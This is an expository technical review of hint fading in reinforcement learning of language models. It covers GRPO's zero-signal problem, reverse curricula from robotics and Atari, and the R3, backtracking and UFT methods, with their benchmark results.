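# Shortening partial-solution hints during reinforcement learning of language models

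## Why hard problems stall reinforcement learning, and what a hint changes

Hint fading trains language models on problems that are too hard for them. The model sees part of a correct solution, called the hint, and gets a reward for finishing the rest. The hint shrinks or disappears as training goes on, in the hope that the model will learn to solve the whole problem alone. Most experiments use mathematics problems and models of about 1 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems.

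The technique is an addition to reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model learns from its own attempts instead of copying examples. In mathematics, the model reads a problem and writes a solution token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), ending in a final answer. A program checks only the final answer, giving a reward of 1 if it matches the known answer and 0 otherwise. Each complete attempt is called a rollout, and training adjusts the model so that rewarded rollouts become more likely and unrewarded ones less likely. "Plain RL" below means this procedure without hints.

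All of this depends on a reward turning up now and then. On a hard problem it may never do so.

### When every attempt fails

Much of the work on hints builds on Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each problem the model produces a group of G rollouts, often eight or sixteen, and GRPO scores each one against the others:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

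Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout i, and $A_i$ is its advantage. A positive advantage raises the probability of the tokens in that rollout, and a negative one lowers it. Suppose one of eight rollouts is correct. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the correct rollout gets an advantage of +2.65 and each incorrect one gets −0.38. If four of the eight are correct, each correct rollout gets +1 and each incorrect one gets −1.

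If all eight rollouts are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the numerator and the standard deviation are both zero. Implementations such as the one in *AgentMath* (2025) add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero, which makes the advantage zero. The reward then contributes no gradient, so the model learns nothing from the eight attempts. The original GRPO objective also penalizes drift from a reference model. This penalty still applies to a failed group, but it carries no information about the problem. The advantage is also zero when every rollout is right, but this matters less because the model can already do the problem.

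Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derived how the signal varies between these extremes. When k of G rollouts are correct, the GRPO update on a problem is the contrast between the correct and incorrect rollouts, multiplied by $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. The multiplier is 0.5 when half the rollouts are correct, 0.33 when one in eight is correct, and 0 when none are. The result is exact for right-or-wrong rewards at the first update after sampling.

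Failed groups are common on real training sets. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, on the mathematics problems in DAPO-Math-17K. With 32 attempts per problem, it solved fewer than half of them even once. The 16,000-token limit on each attempt may have caused some of those failures, since the paper warns that a tight limit cuts off long solutions and makes easy problems seem hard. Bay and Yearick used the success rates of Llama-3.1-8B on 215,608 problems from another collection, Big-Math, to estimate how many would yield no signal. At a group size of eight, the share is 44%, though that includes problems on which all eight attempts succeed.

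Two obvious repairs do not go very far. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used variant of GRPO, throws out the all-right and all-wrong groups and samples other problems until the batch is full. This keeps the updates useful, but the hard problems simply drop out of training, which is the objection that *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) raises. The alternative is to keep sampling the same problem until something works. If the model succeeds with probability p, *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) puts the expected number of attempts needed to see both a success and a failure at

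$$\frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 1.$$

Getting the first usable group for a single problem takes about ten attempts at a success rate of 10%, which is practical, but about a thousand at a success rate of 0.1%.

### Ten steps at even odds

A simple calculation in *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (Amani, Lotfi and colleagues, 2025) shows why hints help. It considers a solution of n steps, each correct with probability p. For example, if n = 10 and p = 1/2, a full attempt succeeds on average once in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, attempts. If the model is shown the first nine steps, it has only one left to write and succeeds half the time.

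What matters to GRPO is how often a group contains both successes and failures. For a group of size G that probability is $1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$, where p is now the success rate of the whole attempt. For a group of eight:

| Steps shown | Success rate of one attempt | Groups of eight with both outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 in 2 | 99.2% |
| 8 | 1 in 4 | 90.0% |
| 7 | 1 in 8 | 65.6% |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 22.4% |
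| 0 | 1 in 1,024 | 0.8% |

Without a hint, about one group in 128 teaches the model anything. With nine steps shown, about one group in 128 fails to.

The table gives success rates for a model that has not yet learned anything. Hint fading does better than the lower rows suggest because the model learns between one row and the next. Training starts with nine steps shown and continues until the model writes step ten reliably. The hint then shrinks to eight steps, so the model must write steps nine and ten. Because it can already write step ten, its success rate is about one in two instead of one in four. Once it writes step nine reliably, the hint shrinks to seven steps, and again only one step is new. When the hint is gone, the model must write all ten steps, but it already knows nine of them. The success rate therefore starts at about one in two in each of the ten stages, compared with 1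 in 1,024 for an untrained model attempting the whole problem without a hint.

The calculation makes some generous assumptions, including that the model retains the steps it has learned. Training can tolerate a little forgetting. If the model gets each practised step right only 90% of the time, an attempt at the last stage succeeds 19% of the time, and 82% of groups still contain both successes and failures. But if practising the early steps returns the later ones to even odds, the chance of success falls back to 1 in 1,024.

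Another assumption is that a solution can be divided into steps. Amani and colleagues concede that real reasoning often has no clear boundaries between steps. They also concede that problems in one training set differ in length and difficulty, so cutting the solution at a point that helps on one problem may be useless on another.

The assumption that all steps are equally hard does the most to make the method look better than it is. Suppose nine of the ten steps are trivial and the other, a clever construction in the middle, occurs to the model once in a thousand attempts. A hint that includes the construction makes the problem easy, but one that stops just short of it leaves the success rate at one in a thousand, so about 0.8% of groups of eight attempts will contain a success. Shortening the hint shows which step is hard but doesn't break it into easier steps. *Reuse your FLOPs* (Setlur,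 Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in practice. When a model was shown more and more of a correct solution to each of five hard problems, its accuracy stayed near zero until the revealed part reached a key idea, and then jumped.

The theory in *QuestA* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) assumes conditions that favour hints. In its two-step example, the model gets each half of the solution right with the same small probability, and a hint that supplies one half cuts the number of attempts needed to roughly its square root. If each half has a one in a hundred chance, the model needs about a hundred attempts instead of ten thousand. The formal definition also requires that the model could have written the hint itself with some modest probability, which excludes a construction the model would almost never think of.

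### Finding a reward and knowing what earned it

A hint makes it easier to get any reward at all (exploration) and to work out which parts of an attempt caused its success or failure (credit assignment). The calculation above covers only exploration.

As *DeepSeekMath* describes it, GRPO in its usual form gives every token of a rollout the same advantage, which depends only on the final answer. In the ten-step problem with no hint, a failed attempt contains about five correct steps on average. If any other attempt in the group succeeds, GRPO penalizes those correct steps as much as the wrong ones. Getting the first step right raises the chance of reward only from zero to 1 in 512, so the reward carries almost no information about whether that step was right. With nine steps shown, the model writes only the last one, so the reward depends entirely on whether that step is correct.

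Successful attempts have a milder version of this problem. In the toy example, success means that all ten steps were right, but a real solution that reaches the correct answer may include a detour or mistakes that cancelled out, and training reinforces those tokens as much as the rest.

One can address either difficulty on its own. Sampling more rollouts helps with exploration. A group of 1,024 would contain at least one success on the unaided ten-step problem about 63% of the time, but credit would still be spread across all the steps. *DeepSeekMath* also tried process supervision, in which a second model scores each reasoning step. This assigns credit more precisely, provided that the second model can tell a good step from a bad one.

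A hint leaves the model fewer steps to get right and fewer that could be blamed for a failure. Setlur and colleagues found that gradients in their hinted runs were larger on average and less noisy than in plain RL. Larger gradients are expected when groups of rollouts are no longer all failures. The researchers attribute the lower noise to shorter rollouts, since the model samples fewer than half as many tokens per batch. When a model trained with hints beats one trained without them, the final score alone can't be used to tell whether it found solutions that plain RL would never have reached or learned sooner from clearer feedback.

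### Counting what a model can solve

Pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct, comes closest to separating those cases. For a problem with success rate p, it equals $1-(1-p)^k$. With k = 1 and no hint in the prompt, it is the hint-free pass rate, which matters to someone who wants one answer. With k in the hundreds, it measures coverage, meaning which problems the model can solve at all, however rarely.

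Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers estimate pass@k from a finite sample. Putting the observed success rate into the formula gives a biased estimate, as Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, pointed out. They draw n attempts, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

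for each problem, then average over problems. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k attempts that contain no correct one. Say a model makes four attempts and one is right. Of the six possible pairs, three include the correct attempt, so the estimate of pass@2 is 0.5. The naive formula gives $1 - 0.75^2$, or about 0.44, and it errs on the low side on average. The sampling settings matter as well. Chen and colleagues found that a large k favours a higher temperature, the setting that controls how varied the samples are, so two pass@k curves are comparable only if each model had a fair choice of temperature.

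The chance that a training group of G rollouts contains at least one success is pass@G. A model that fails a problem at one value of k may still be able to solve it. Without a hint, the ten-step problem has a pass@32 of about 3%, so a test like the one in *POPE* would nearly always count it as unsolved, even though the model solves it once in a thousand tries.

Setlur and colleagues chose 1,000 problems on which their Llama model had a measured pass@512 of zero, then kept sampling from the same model until it had solved each problem once. They used those solutions as hints. The model could therefore already write everything in the hints, given enough attempts, so a later gain in pass@32 does not show that it learned to solve problems it previously could not solve at all.

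### Where the hint goes and what the update touches

Methods differ in where they put the hint. *QuestA* puts it in the question. One of its training problems is to find the possible values of f(1000), given an equation that f must satisfy. The hint, placed below the problem under a heading that marks it as a partial solution, is that applying f twice returns the original number and that f leaves every odd number unchanged. The model then starts its answer from the beginning. *POPE* also puts the partial solution in the prompt, but adds an instruction to study it and continue from where it ends.

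Amani and colleagues use the first part of the reference solution as the hint. The model receives the question followed by the hint, as though it had already written that part, and produces the next token.

A model given the hint in its question can restate it, check it, or take another path, so it gets some practice at starting solutions, but it must be able to follow the instruction. If the hint is instead the start of the model's answer, the model gets no such practice while the hint is there, and it has to continue prose that may be unlike its own.

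A separate choice concerns the update. Let x be the problem, let the hint be tokens 1 to h of the answer, and let the model write tokens h+1 to m. A suffix-only update uses the gradient

$$A \sum_{t=h+1}^{m} \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where π is the model's probability for the next token and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. The hint tokens appear only as context, to the right of the bar. No term in the sum makes the model more likely to write them. An update that also imitates the hint adds a second sum, over tokens 1 to h, which raises the probability of the hint directly, as ordinary supervised training would. When the hint sits in the question the update is normally suffix-only anyway, since these methods do not train the model to write its own prompts.

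Forcing a model to imitate a small number of correct solutions to hard problems encourages memorising, because the model gives such solutions very low probability, almost by definition. This is a drawback of imitation, even though it seems the direct way to teach the missing part. When Setlur and colleagues used supervised training on complete correct solutions before RL, the variety of the model's output collapsed, and pass@64 fell after about 100 RL iterations. Because they trained on whole solutions, the result is stronger evidence against heavy imitation than against a light imitation term on a short hint.

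### How a model learns to do without the hint

With suffix-only updates, the model never trains on the hint's tokens, yet at test time it must solve that part of the problem by itself. It could easily learn a skill that works only when the hint is present, a failure called hint reliance in this report. Hint-free performance can still improve in three ways.

**Skills learned with hints carry over to problems without them.** A language model uses the same parameters in every context, so practice at finishing a solution can change how it begins one. To test this, Setlur and colleagues trained only on problems with a hint and measured accuracy at every hint length, including none. Accuracy rose first near the lengths used in training, then at shorter ones, and finally without any hint. When the training hints were all very long, the transfer was much slower, though still measurable after 800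 steps.

How far this goes probably depends on how similar the two parts are. If step one of a solution uses the same algebra as step ten, practice on step ten should help with step one. If step one is an unusual trick, it is hard to see why it would. In an experiment from the same paper that fits this reading, the researchers trained a model on one hard problem with a different problem and its full solution in the prompt. When the same strategy solved both problems, pass@4 reached 63% on the training problem and 60% on the one in the prompt, which the model had never practised. Plain RL on the training problem alone reached 18%. The advantage disappeared when the problem in the prompt was unrelated. However, the experiment used only three problems, and the hint was the solution to another problem rather than the start of the solution to the same one.

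Qu and colleagues give a more specific explanation, which they call stitching. Models that reason at length tend to revisit earlier steps, so in a hinted rollout they often work through the hint's content again in their own words. Training does update the model on those words, which resemble what it might write without a hint.

**Shortening the hint makes the model write steps it was previously shown.** As in the ten-step example, this moves backward through the solution. A step inside the hint gets no gradient, but once the hint ends before that step, the model must write it, and the step receives advantages like any other. The process covers the whole solution only if the hint shrinks to nothing. Setlur and colleagues cut their hints at random points between 40% and 80% of the solution, so the model never wrote the first 40% on a hinted problem and had to learn that part some other way,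 if at all.

**Most methods also include some rollouts without a hint.** Setlur and colleagues use three hinted problems for every unhinted one, *POPE* uses equal numbers, and Amani and colleagues occasionally set the hint length to zero so that training resembles the test. At first these rollouts fail as they would in plain RL, but they become useful as the model gets better at the later steps. In the ten-step example, a model that has mastered the last five steps succeeds unaided once in 32 attempts, and 22% of its groups of eight rollouts contain both successes and failures, compared with 0.8% at the start. Each unaided success also reinforces the opening steps. Setlur and colleagues saw fewer all-failure groups on their unhinted problems than plain RL produced, but their runs included unhinted practice from the beginning, so the measurement doesn't separate the effect of mixing from what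 carried over from the hinted problems.

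## Starting near the end: Montezuma's Revenge and R3

The idea of practising the last step first, as in the ten-step example, comes from robotics and video games, where rewards can be extremely rare. A robot arm that moves at random will almost never turn a key in a lock. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, a player pressing random buttons earns a reward about once in half a million steps.

### A robot arm and an Atari game

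In *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Florensa, Held and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to turn a key in a lock and to slide a ring onto a peg, rewarding it only for finishing. They supplied one state in which the task was already done. Short bursts of random movement from that state produced nearby starting positions, and the arm learned to reach the goal from them. They then generated new starting positions in the same way from those where the arm succeeded between 10% and 90% of the time. To prevent forgetting, they drew a third of the starts in each round from a store of earlier ones.

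When the researchers instead spread the starting positions over the whole area from the beginning of training, the arm succeeded about 10% of the time with the ring and 2% with the key, and only from positions where the task was nearly done. With the reverse curriculum, it learned to succeed from a wide range of distant positions. The method needs a simulator that can put the arm in any chosen state and a task that random movements can undo.

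Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, replaced the random movements with a recording. They played the game once for about 15 minutes and scored 71,500 points, using a tool that let them rewind and correct their mistakes. Training begins with a reset point at the end of this recording. Each of 1,024 parallel workers loads a saved state from a short window just before the reset point, and the agent plays on from there. An attempt succeeds if the agent scores at least as many points as the recording did over the same stretch. Whenever at least 20% of attempts succeed, the reset point moves back by a fixed amount, until it reaches the start of the game.

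The agent's network has a memory, so each worker first replays the few recorded moves before its starting state. The algorithm doesn't train on those moves, which makes this an early case of a suffix-only update.

Salimans and Chen found that the benefit of the demonstration depended on moving the starting point backward, which earlier work that started games from demonstration states had not done. They also tried a schedule fixed in advance and concluded that on hard games the starting point has to move in response to the agent's success. They give no figures for either comparison.

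They do measure the saving on a toy problem, a walk along a cliff where one of two actions leads forward and the other over the edge. This is the ten-step example with even odds and N steps instead of ten. Learning from the beginning takes time exponential in N, while the backward method takes time proportional to N², because there are N stages and the attempts get longer as the start moves back. In *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, Xi, Chen and colleagues (2024) cite the same work as showing that the time is linear in N, which is right if one counts attempts instead of steps.

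On Montezuma's Revenge, the trained agent scored 74,500, against 41,098 for the best earlier method in Salimans and Chen's comparison. It went beyond the human player's solution it had started from, collecting diamonds the player had missed and using a key that reappears after a while, which the agent's designers had not known about.

However, the score depended heavily on near-perfect control. When the game repeated the agent's previous action with 25% probability at each frame, the average score fell to 10,000. Replacing 1% of the agent's actions with random ones lowered the average to 8,400. The researchers could not find settings that worked for the full length of two other games, Gravitar and Pitfall. Training took two weeks on 128 graphics processors, so they did not have the resources to check whether a second run would give the same result. A later robotics method, *Reverse Forward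 Curriculum Learning for Extreme Sample and Demonstration Efficiency* (2024), adds a second stage that widens the range of starting states once the reverse curriculum has produced a policy that works from a few of them.

### What carries over to text

Resetting a game requires an emulator that can save and reload its state. In Xi and colleagues' setup, a language model's state is the prompt plus the text written so far. If the first half of a solution follows the question, the model is in exactly the state it would have reached by writing that half itself. Cutting a finished solution after any token recovers an earlier state, so Salimans and Chen's method transfers easily to language models. Florensa's method has no obvious counterpart, because adding random tokens to a finished solution does not lead back to an earlier point in the reasoning.

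A hint inside the question, as in *QuestA* or *POPE*, does not reset the state in this way, because the model can still start from scratch. The model can therefore succeed without being able to finish from the point where the hint ends. The backward argument relies on that ability, because it assumes that shortening the hint by one step leaves only one new step to learn.

Even with an exact reset, the model will rarely reach the same state when it later works without a hint, because it will phrase the early steps differently or take them in another order. Salimans and Chen had the same problem because their agent could seldom reproduce the recorded states exactly and had to handle similar ones.

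The Atari agent was also tested on the one game it trained on, whereas a language model trains on thousands of problems and is then tested on new ones. Moving the start back to the beginning on every training problem would be no use if the model had learned only those problems.

### R3: every starting point at once

Xi and colleagues applied the backward method to language models in R3, short for "Learning Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning". They cut each reference solution at several points, at line breaks if it had any and at even intervals otherwise, and used the part before each cut as a hint. Using more than five or six starting points brought no clear benefit. A correct final answer earned a reward of 1, and on the mathematics tasks a wrong answer still earned 0.1 or 0.2 if it was a number. The updates were suffix-only and used Proximal Policy Optimization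 (PPO), an older algorithm that compares each attempt's reward with a learned estimate of expected reward instead of a group average.

The researchers tried two ways of using the starting points. The staged version trains first on the starting points nearest the end, then on progressively earlier ones, and finally on the bare question. The mixed version puts them all into one dataset and trains on them together. R3 is the mixed version. Its proportions of long and short hints stay the same throughout training, so strictly speaking it does not fade its hints.

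Xi and colleagues mixed the stages because, when they trained on them in sequence, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, dropped sharply at each new stage. With the mixed version, accuracy improved steadily. They suggest that the staged model overfitted to simple patterns in the early stages and then forgot some of what it had learned. Florensa's store of old starting positions addressed the same problem.

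The main experiments used Llama2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on eight tasks. GSM8K and SVAMP are mathematics word problems. The two BoardgameQA sets require logical reasoning from contradictory information, MNLI and SNLI ask whether one sentence follows from another, and the two RACE sets test reading comprehension. Every RL run began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates the complete reference solutions. The scores are percentages of correct answers without a hint:

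| Task | SFT only | Plain RL | Staged | Mixed (R3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 41.6 | 44.7 | 47.7 | 50.5 |
| SVAMP | 58.4 | 57.3 | 61.0 | 64.4 |
| BoardgameQA, main | 62.5 | 65.5 | 67.0 | 67.8 |
| BoardgameQA, conflict | 57.3 | 58.2 | 58.6 | 59.4 |
| MNLI | 65.4 | 66.2 | 67.7 | 72.3 |
| SNLI | 68.0 | 69.6 | 68.0 | 72.8 |
| RACE, high school | 60.5 | 61.5 | 63.0 | 68.5 |
| RACE, middle school | 68.0 | 69.0 | 69.5 | 71.5 |
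| Average | 60.2 | 61.5 | 62.8 | 65.6 |

On average, R3 beat plain RL by 4.1 points and the staged version beat plain RL by 1.3. Staging alone produced about half of R3's gain on the two mathematics sets, but about a sixth of it on the other six sets.

Two of the three largest gains came on MNLI and RACE's high-school reading set, where exploration can hardly have been the obstacle. MNLI has three possible answers and RACE has four, so even a guess earns a reward fairly often. If these gains are real, clearer credit assignment explains them better than access to otherwise unreachable solutions. They may also be partly luck. The MNLI scores all match whole numbers of correct answers out of 130, which suggests that the test set was very small and that R3 beat plain RL by eight questions. Chance is a less likely explanation for R3's lead on GSM8K, whose standard test set has 1,319 problems.

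R3 also worked when the model wrote a Python program for each GSM8K problem instead of reasoning in words. It beat plain RL by 3.2 points with Galactica, 5.8 with Llama2 and 3.5 with Codellama, three models of about 7 billion parameters.

The researchers then removed one starting point at a time. Without the starting points nearest the end, where the model has least to write, R3's GSM8K score fell from 50.5 to 48.9. Without those furthest from the end, it fell to 44.7, the same as plain RL. The other three tasks in this test showed the same pattern, with scores slightly below plain RL when the furthest starting points were missing. Practice with long hints was of little use unless the model also practised writing nearly everything itself. Three reward schemes that gave more for completing longer stretches lowered the GSM8K score to between 41.9 and 44.1, and a fourth that gave less for them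 lowered it to 45.1.

The size of the GSM8K gain calls for some caution. R3 scored 50.5 with specific settings for the penalty for drifting from the initial model and the partial reward for wrong numerical answers. Changing either setting lowered the score to between 44.1 and 46.6. Xi and colleagues write that R3 without the partial reward still beats plain RL, but in their tables it scored 44.6 and plain RL scored 44.7. They report results for different settings only for R3, so it is unclear how much plain RL would have gained from the same tuning.

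The preference for mixing seems to contradict Salimans and Chen, who needed a moving start, but the tasks' difference in difficulty could explain this. In Montezuma's Revenge, an attempt from the beginning has practically no chance until the agent has mastered the later rooms, so early practice from the beginning would be wasted. The Llama model already solved 42% of GSM8K problems without a hint before RL, so practice from every starting point was productive from the beginning of training. On a synthetic task where unaided attempts almost never succeed, Amani and colleagues found R3 far slower than a schedule that adapts to success.

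The staged version was also a weaker form of the Atari method, because its published algorithm moves from one stage to the next without checking whether the model is ready. Salimans and Chen had found that check crucial, so staged RL's poor results are stronger evidence against fixed stages than against moving the start backward. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2025) object in *UFT* that mixing keeps supplying hints throughout training, even though the model will have none at test time.

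### The same dataset, no gain

A month after R3 appeared, Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, reported a similar experiment that failed. They adapted Salimans and Chen's method, which they call backtracking, to GSM8K. Each problem started with about 90% of its solution shown. Whenever the model solved a problem from its current hint, they removed the hint's last step for the next time that problem came up. The final model did no better than one trained with ordinary PPO.

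Havrilla and colleagues blame limited exploration. In their view, pretraining and supervised fine-tuning had already narrowed the solutions the model would try. They guess that backtracking might do better on a harder dataset with more intermediate steps.

Task difficulty can't explain why R3 succeeded where backtracking failed, because both teams used GSM8K. The models don't explain it either. Both were 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models given supervised fine-tuning on GSM8K, and their scores were similar. Havrilla's model scored 41% before RL and 44% after plain RL, while Xi's scored 41.6% and 44.7%. Both teams also used PPO with the same penalty for drift.

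Backtracking's schedule is closer to the staged version of R3 than to the mixed one, because it stops using a hint length on a problem once the model has succeeded with it. But the hints shorten at a different pace for each problem, which should soften the abrupt transitions that hurt staged RL. Even with those transitions, staged RL gained three points on GSM8K.

A more promising explanation is that the hints did not shrink far enough. Havrilla and colleagues sampled four attempts per question in their main PPO runs and trained for 4,000 update steps. Given their batch sizes, that comes to about 256,000 attempts, or roughly nine visits to each of some 7,000 training questions. Their plain PPO models reached peak accuracy after about 60,000 attempts, or two visits per question. If the backtracking runs had similar settings and peaked as early, most problems would still have had a hint at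 that point. The hints would then be expected to give no advantage, because R3 lost its advantage in an ablation that removed the starts that leave nearly everything to the model. Havrilla and colleagues do not report how far the hints had shrunk, so this explanation remains a guess.

The difference in reward is another possible explanation. Havrilla's PPO normally rewarded only correct answers, and R3 without its partial reward scored 44.6, within a point of Havrilla's plain PPO. The teams also chose their final models differently. Xi and colleagues report the best performance over 50 passes through the data, whereas Havrilla and colleagues picked a checkpoint using a separate validation set. Reporting the best of many scores tends to overstate a method's performance, although Xi's plain RL baseline benefited in the same way.

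Neither experiment provides much evidence about problems on which every attempt fails. Before any RL, Havrilla's fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model had a pass@96 of 72% on GSM8K, so ordinary sampling could already solve most of the problems, and few impossible ones were left for backtracking to help with. R3 improved accuracy on the same dataset, but Xi and colleagues measured single answers and not pass@k at large k, so their results don't show whether their model could solve anything that the fine-tuned one could not have solved with repeated sampling.

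## UFT: shortening hints on a fixed schedule

Unified Fine-Tuning (UFT) changes R3 in two ways. It shortens the hints to nothing during training, on a schedule that doesn't depend on the model's performance, and it trains the model to imitate the hint as well as continue from it. Liu and colleagues designed the method partly for small models, which may never find a correct answer in plain RL. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and Llama-3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion.

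### How the hint shrinks

UFT measures hints in sentences. At each training step t, counting from 1, it computes a probability

$$p_t = p_{\text{low}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(p_{\text{high}} - p_{\text{low}})\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi t}{T_{\text{hint}}}\right).$$

In the experiments, $p_{\text{high}}$ is 0.95, $p_{\text{low}}$ is 0.05 and $T_{\text{hint}}$ is 300 steps. The curve is nearly flat at both ends and steepest at step 150. From step 301 to step 500, the model trains without hints.

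For each problem, the algorithm in effect flips one coin per sentence of the solution, each with probability p of landing heads, and shows as many opening sentences as there are heads. For a solution of L sentences, the hint length l follows a binomial distribution,

$$\Pr(l) = \binom{L}{l}\, p^{\,l}\,(1-p)^{L-l},$$

and averages pL sentences. For a solution of five sentences, this gives:

| Training step | p | Average hint, in sentences | Chance of seeing the whole solution | Chance of no hint |
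|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 4.75 | 77% | almost 0 |
| 75 | 0.82 | 4.1 | 37% | 0.02% |
| 150 | 0.50 | 2.5 | 3% | 3% |
| 225 | 0.18 | 0.9 | 0.02% | 37% |
| 300 | 0.05 | 0.25 | almost 0 | 77% |
| 301 to 500 | none | 0 | 0 | 100% |

Most of the solutions have no more than ten sentences, so removing one sentence from every hint at once changes the task abruptly. Liu and colleagues say this makes staged training unstable. Drawing hint lengths at random from a binomial distribution spreads each change over many steps. Halfway through the schedule, five-eighths of the hints have two or three sentences, but every length from zero to five still occurs. When both methods were compared on Qwen2.5-0.5B, with hints removed entirely at step 300, UFT's accuracy curve was smoother than that of staged training and converged faster.

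R3 avoids abrupt changes by using all hint lengths equally often, but it keeps giving hints throughout training. Liu and colleagues write that this often makes performance collapse at test time. In their own results, however, R3 beat plain RL on average for four of the five models.

UFT also gives the model more practice without hints than R3 does. For a five-sentence solution, about 20% of prompts in the first 300 steps and all prompts in the last 200 have no hint, which comes to about 52% of prompts over the run. Drawing the hint length evenly from zero to five sentences would leave 17% without a hint. Any advantage over R3 could therefore come from the extra hint-free practice rather than from gradual shortening. A run that kept 52% of prompts hint-free throughout and drew the other hint lengths evenly would separate the two effects, but Liu and colleagues do not report one.

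The algorithm also never shows more than five sentences, however long the solution is. On a ten-sentence solution, the average hint ratio starts at 0.475 instead of 0.95, and the model must always write at least the last five sentences. So it never gets the easy first stage that the backward argument depends on, where only one step is left to write.

There is no good evidence that a cosine schedule is best. *LANG* (2026) uses one for reasoning in several languages, with a switch that adjusts the hints to each language's difficulty. In *When Metrics Reward the Worst Translations* (2026), which trains Qwen3-8B to evaluate translations, the schedule lowers the chance of giving a hint from 0.8 to zero. A linear schedule beat cosine and exponential ones by about five points. The paper attributes this to the other two schedules keeping hints frequent and then dropping them sharply near the end,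 but that does not match the formulas. The exponential schedule falls fastest at the start, and with the paper's settings, the chance of a hint is about 9% at the midpoint, compared with 40% for the linear schedule. The cosine schedule gives the same number of hints overall as the linear one and falls fastest in the middle. In *Teach to Learn* (2026), a staged exponential schedule scored 51.25% and a linear one 48.25%, and a schedule that responded to training data beat both.

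### Imitating the hint

Suffix-only updates leave the hint tokens alone. UFT adds a term that trains the model on them. If the hint is tokens 1 to h and the model writes tokens h+1 to m, UFT maximizes the expected value of

$$J_{\text{GRPO}}(y_{h+1:m}) \;-\; \beta \sum_{t=h+1}^{m} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) \;+\; \beta \sum_{t=1}^{h} \log \pi\big(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t}\big).$$

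The first part is the usual GRPO objective for the tokens the model wrote. The second part penalizes drift from the reference model at each of those tokens, using KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The third part raises the probability of the hint tokens, written $y^*$. If p were fixed at 0, there would be no hint tokens and the objective would be plain RL. If p were fixed at 1 and the hint were the complete solution, only the third part would remain, which is supervised fine-tuning. UFT starts close to supervised fine-tuning and moves to plain RL.

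The imitation term still provides a gradient when every rollout in a group fails and the reward provides none. It also trains the model on the sentences that hints often supply, which the model gets less practice writing itself. During the first 300 steps, the hint for a five-sentence solution includes the first sentence about 80% of the time and the last sentence about 20% of the time, so the model learns openings mostly through imitation and endings mostly through RL.

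The imitation term may not be negligible, even though its weight β is only 0.001. In the objective as Liu and colleagues write it, GRPO averages over the tokens of an answer, while the imitation term sums over the tokens of the hint. In a 200-token answer with an advantage of 1, each token the model wrote therefore has a weight of 0.005, only five times that of a hint token. β also sets the weight of the drift penalty, so increasing it to strengthen imitation also strengthens that penalty.

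In *Blending Supervised and Reinforcement Fine-Tuning with Prefix Sampling*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) use the reward to set how strongly the model imitates a hint. Their method, Prefix-RFT, gives a hint to one rollout in each group and applies that rollout's advantage to both the hint tokens and the continuation. If the hinted attempt is the only success in a group of eight, GRPO's formula gives it an advantage of 2.65, which strongly raises the hint's probability. If all eight succeed, the advantage is zero and the hint is not reinforced. One drawback is that a correct hint loses probability when the model gets the continuation wrong and another attempt succeeds.

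Huang and colleagues also found that reference tokens can produce much larger gradients than the model's own, because the model assigns them low probability. Of the hint tokens, they therefore train only on those where the model's next-token predictions are most uncertain. Their hint lengths also follow a cosine schedule, but for a different reason. Drawing lengths evenly throughout training would include early tokens in hints far more often than late ones, so the model would seldom imitate how solutions end. Prefix-RFT therefore starts with only long hints and gradually allows shorter ones.

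### Results by model size

Liu and colleagues used three training sets. In Countdown, the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 3, 5, 7 and 13 make 24 as (13 × 5 + 7) ÷ 3. MATH contains competition problems at five difficulty levels, and they kept the three hardest levels. In Knights and Knaves puzzles, each character either always lies or always tells the truth, and the solver works out who does which.

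For every model and method, they trained three versions, one on each dataset, and averaged the versions' scores on each test. The Countdown scores below are therefore lower than those of a model trained on Countdown, because two of the three versions were trained on other datasets. These scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Test | SFT only | Plain RL | SFT, then RL | R3 | UFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
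| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Countdown | 11.2 | 8.3 | 17.5 | 10.0 | 17.2 |
| | MATH | 4.9 | 3.8 | 8.7 | 9.9 | 13.2 |
| | Knights and Knaves | 1.9 | 0.0 | 7.1 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Countdown | 13.5 | 27.9 | 20.5 | 23.6 | 24.5 |
| | MATH | 12.5 | 24.8 | 15.7 | 28.1 | 34.1 |
| | Knights and Knaves | 5.3 | 3.0 | 11.1 | 11.5 | 10.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Countdown | 15.1 | 34.1 | 17.6 | 27.1 | 31.4 |
| | MATH | 24.3 | 45.7 | 26.5 | 44.0 | 47.0 |
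| | Knights and Knaves | 10.2 | 30.3 | 19.6 | 24.8 | 26.1 |
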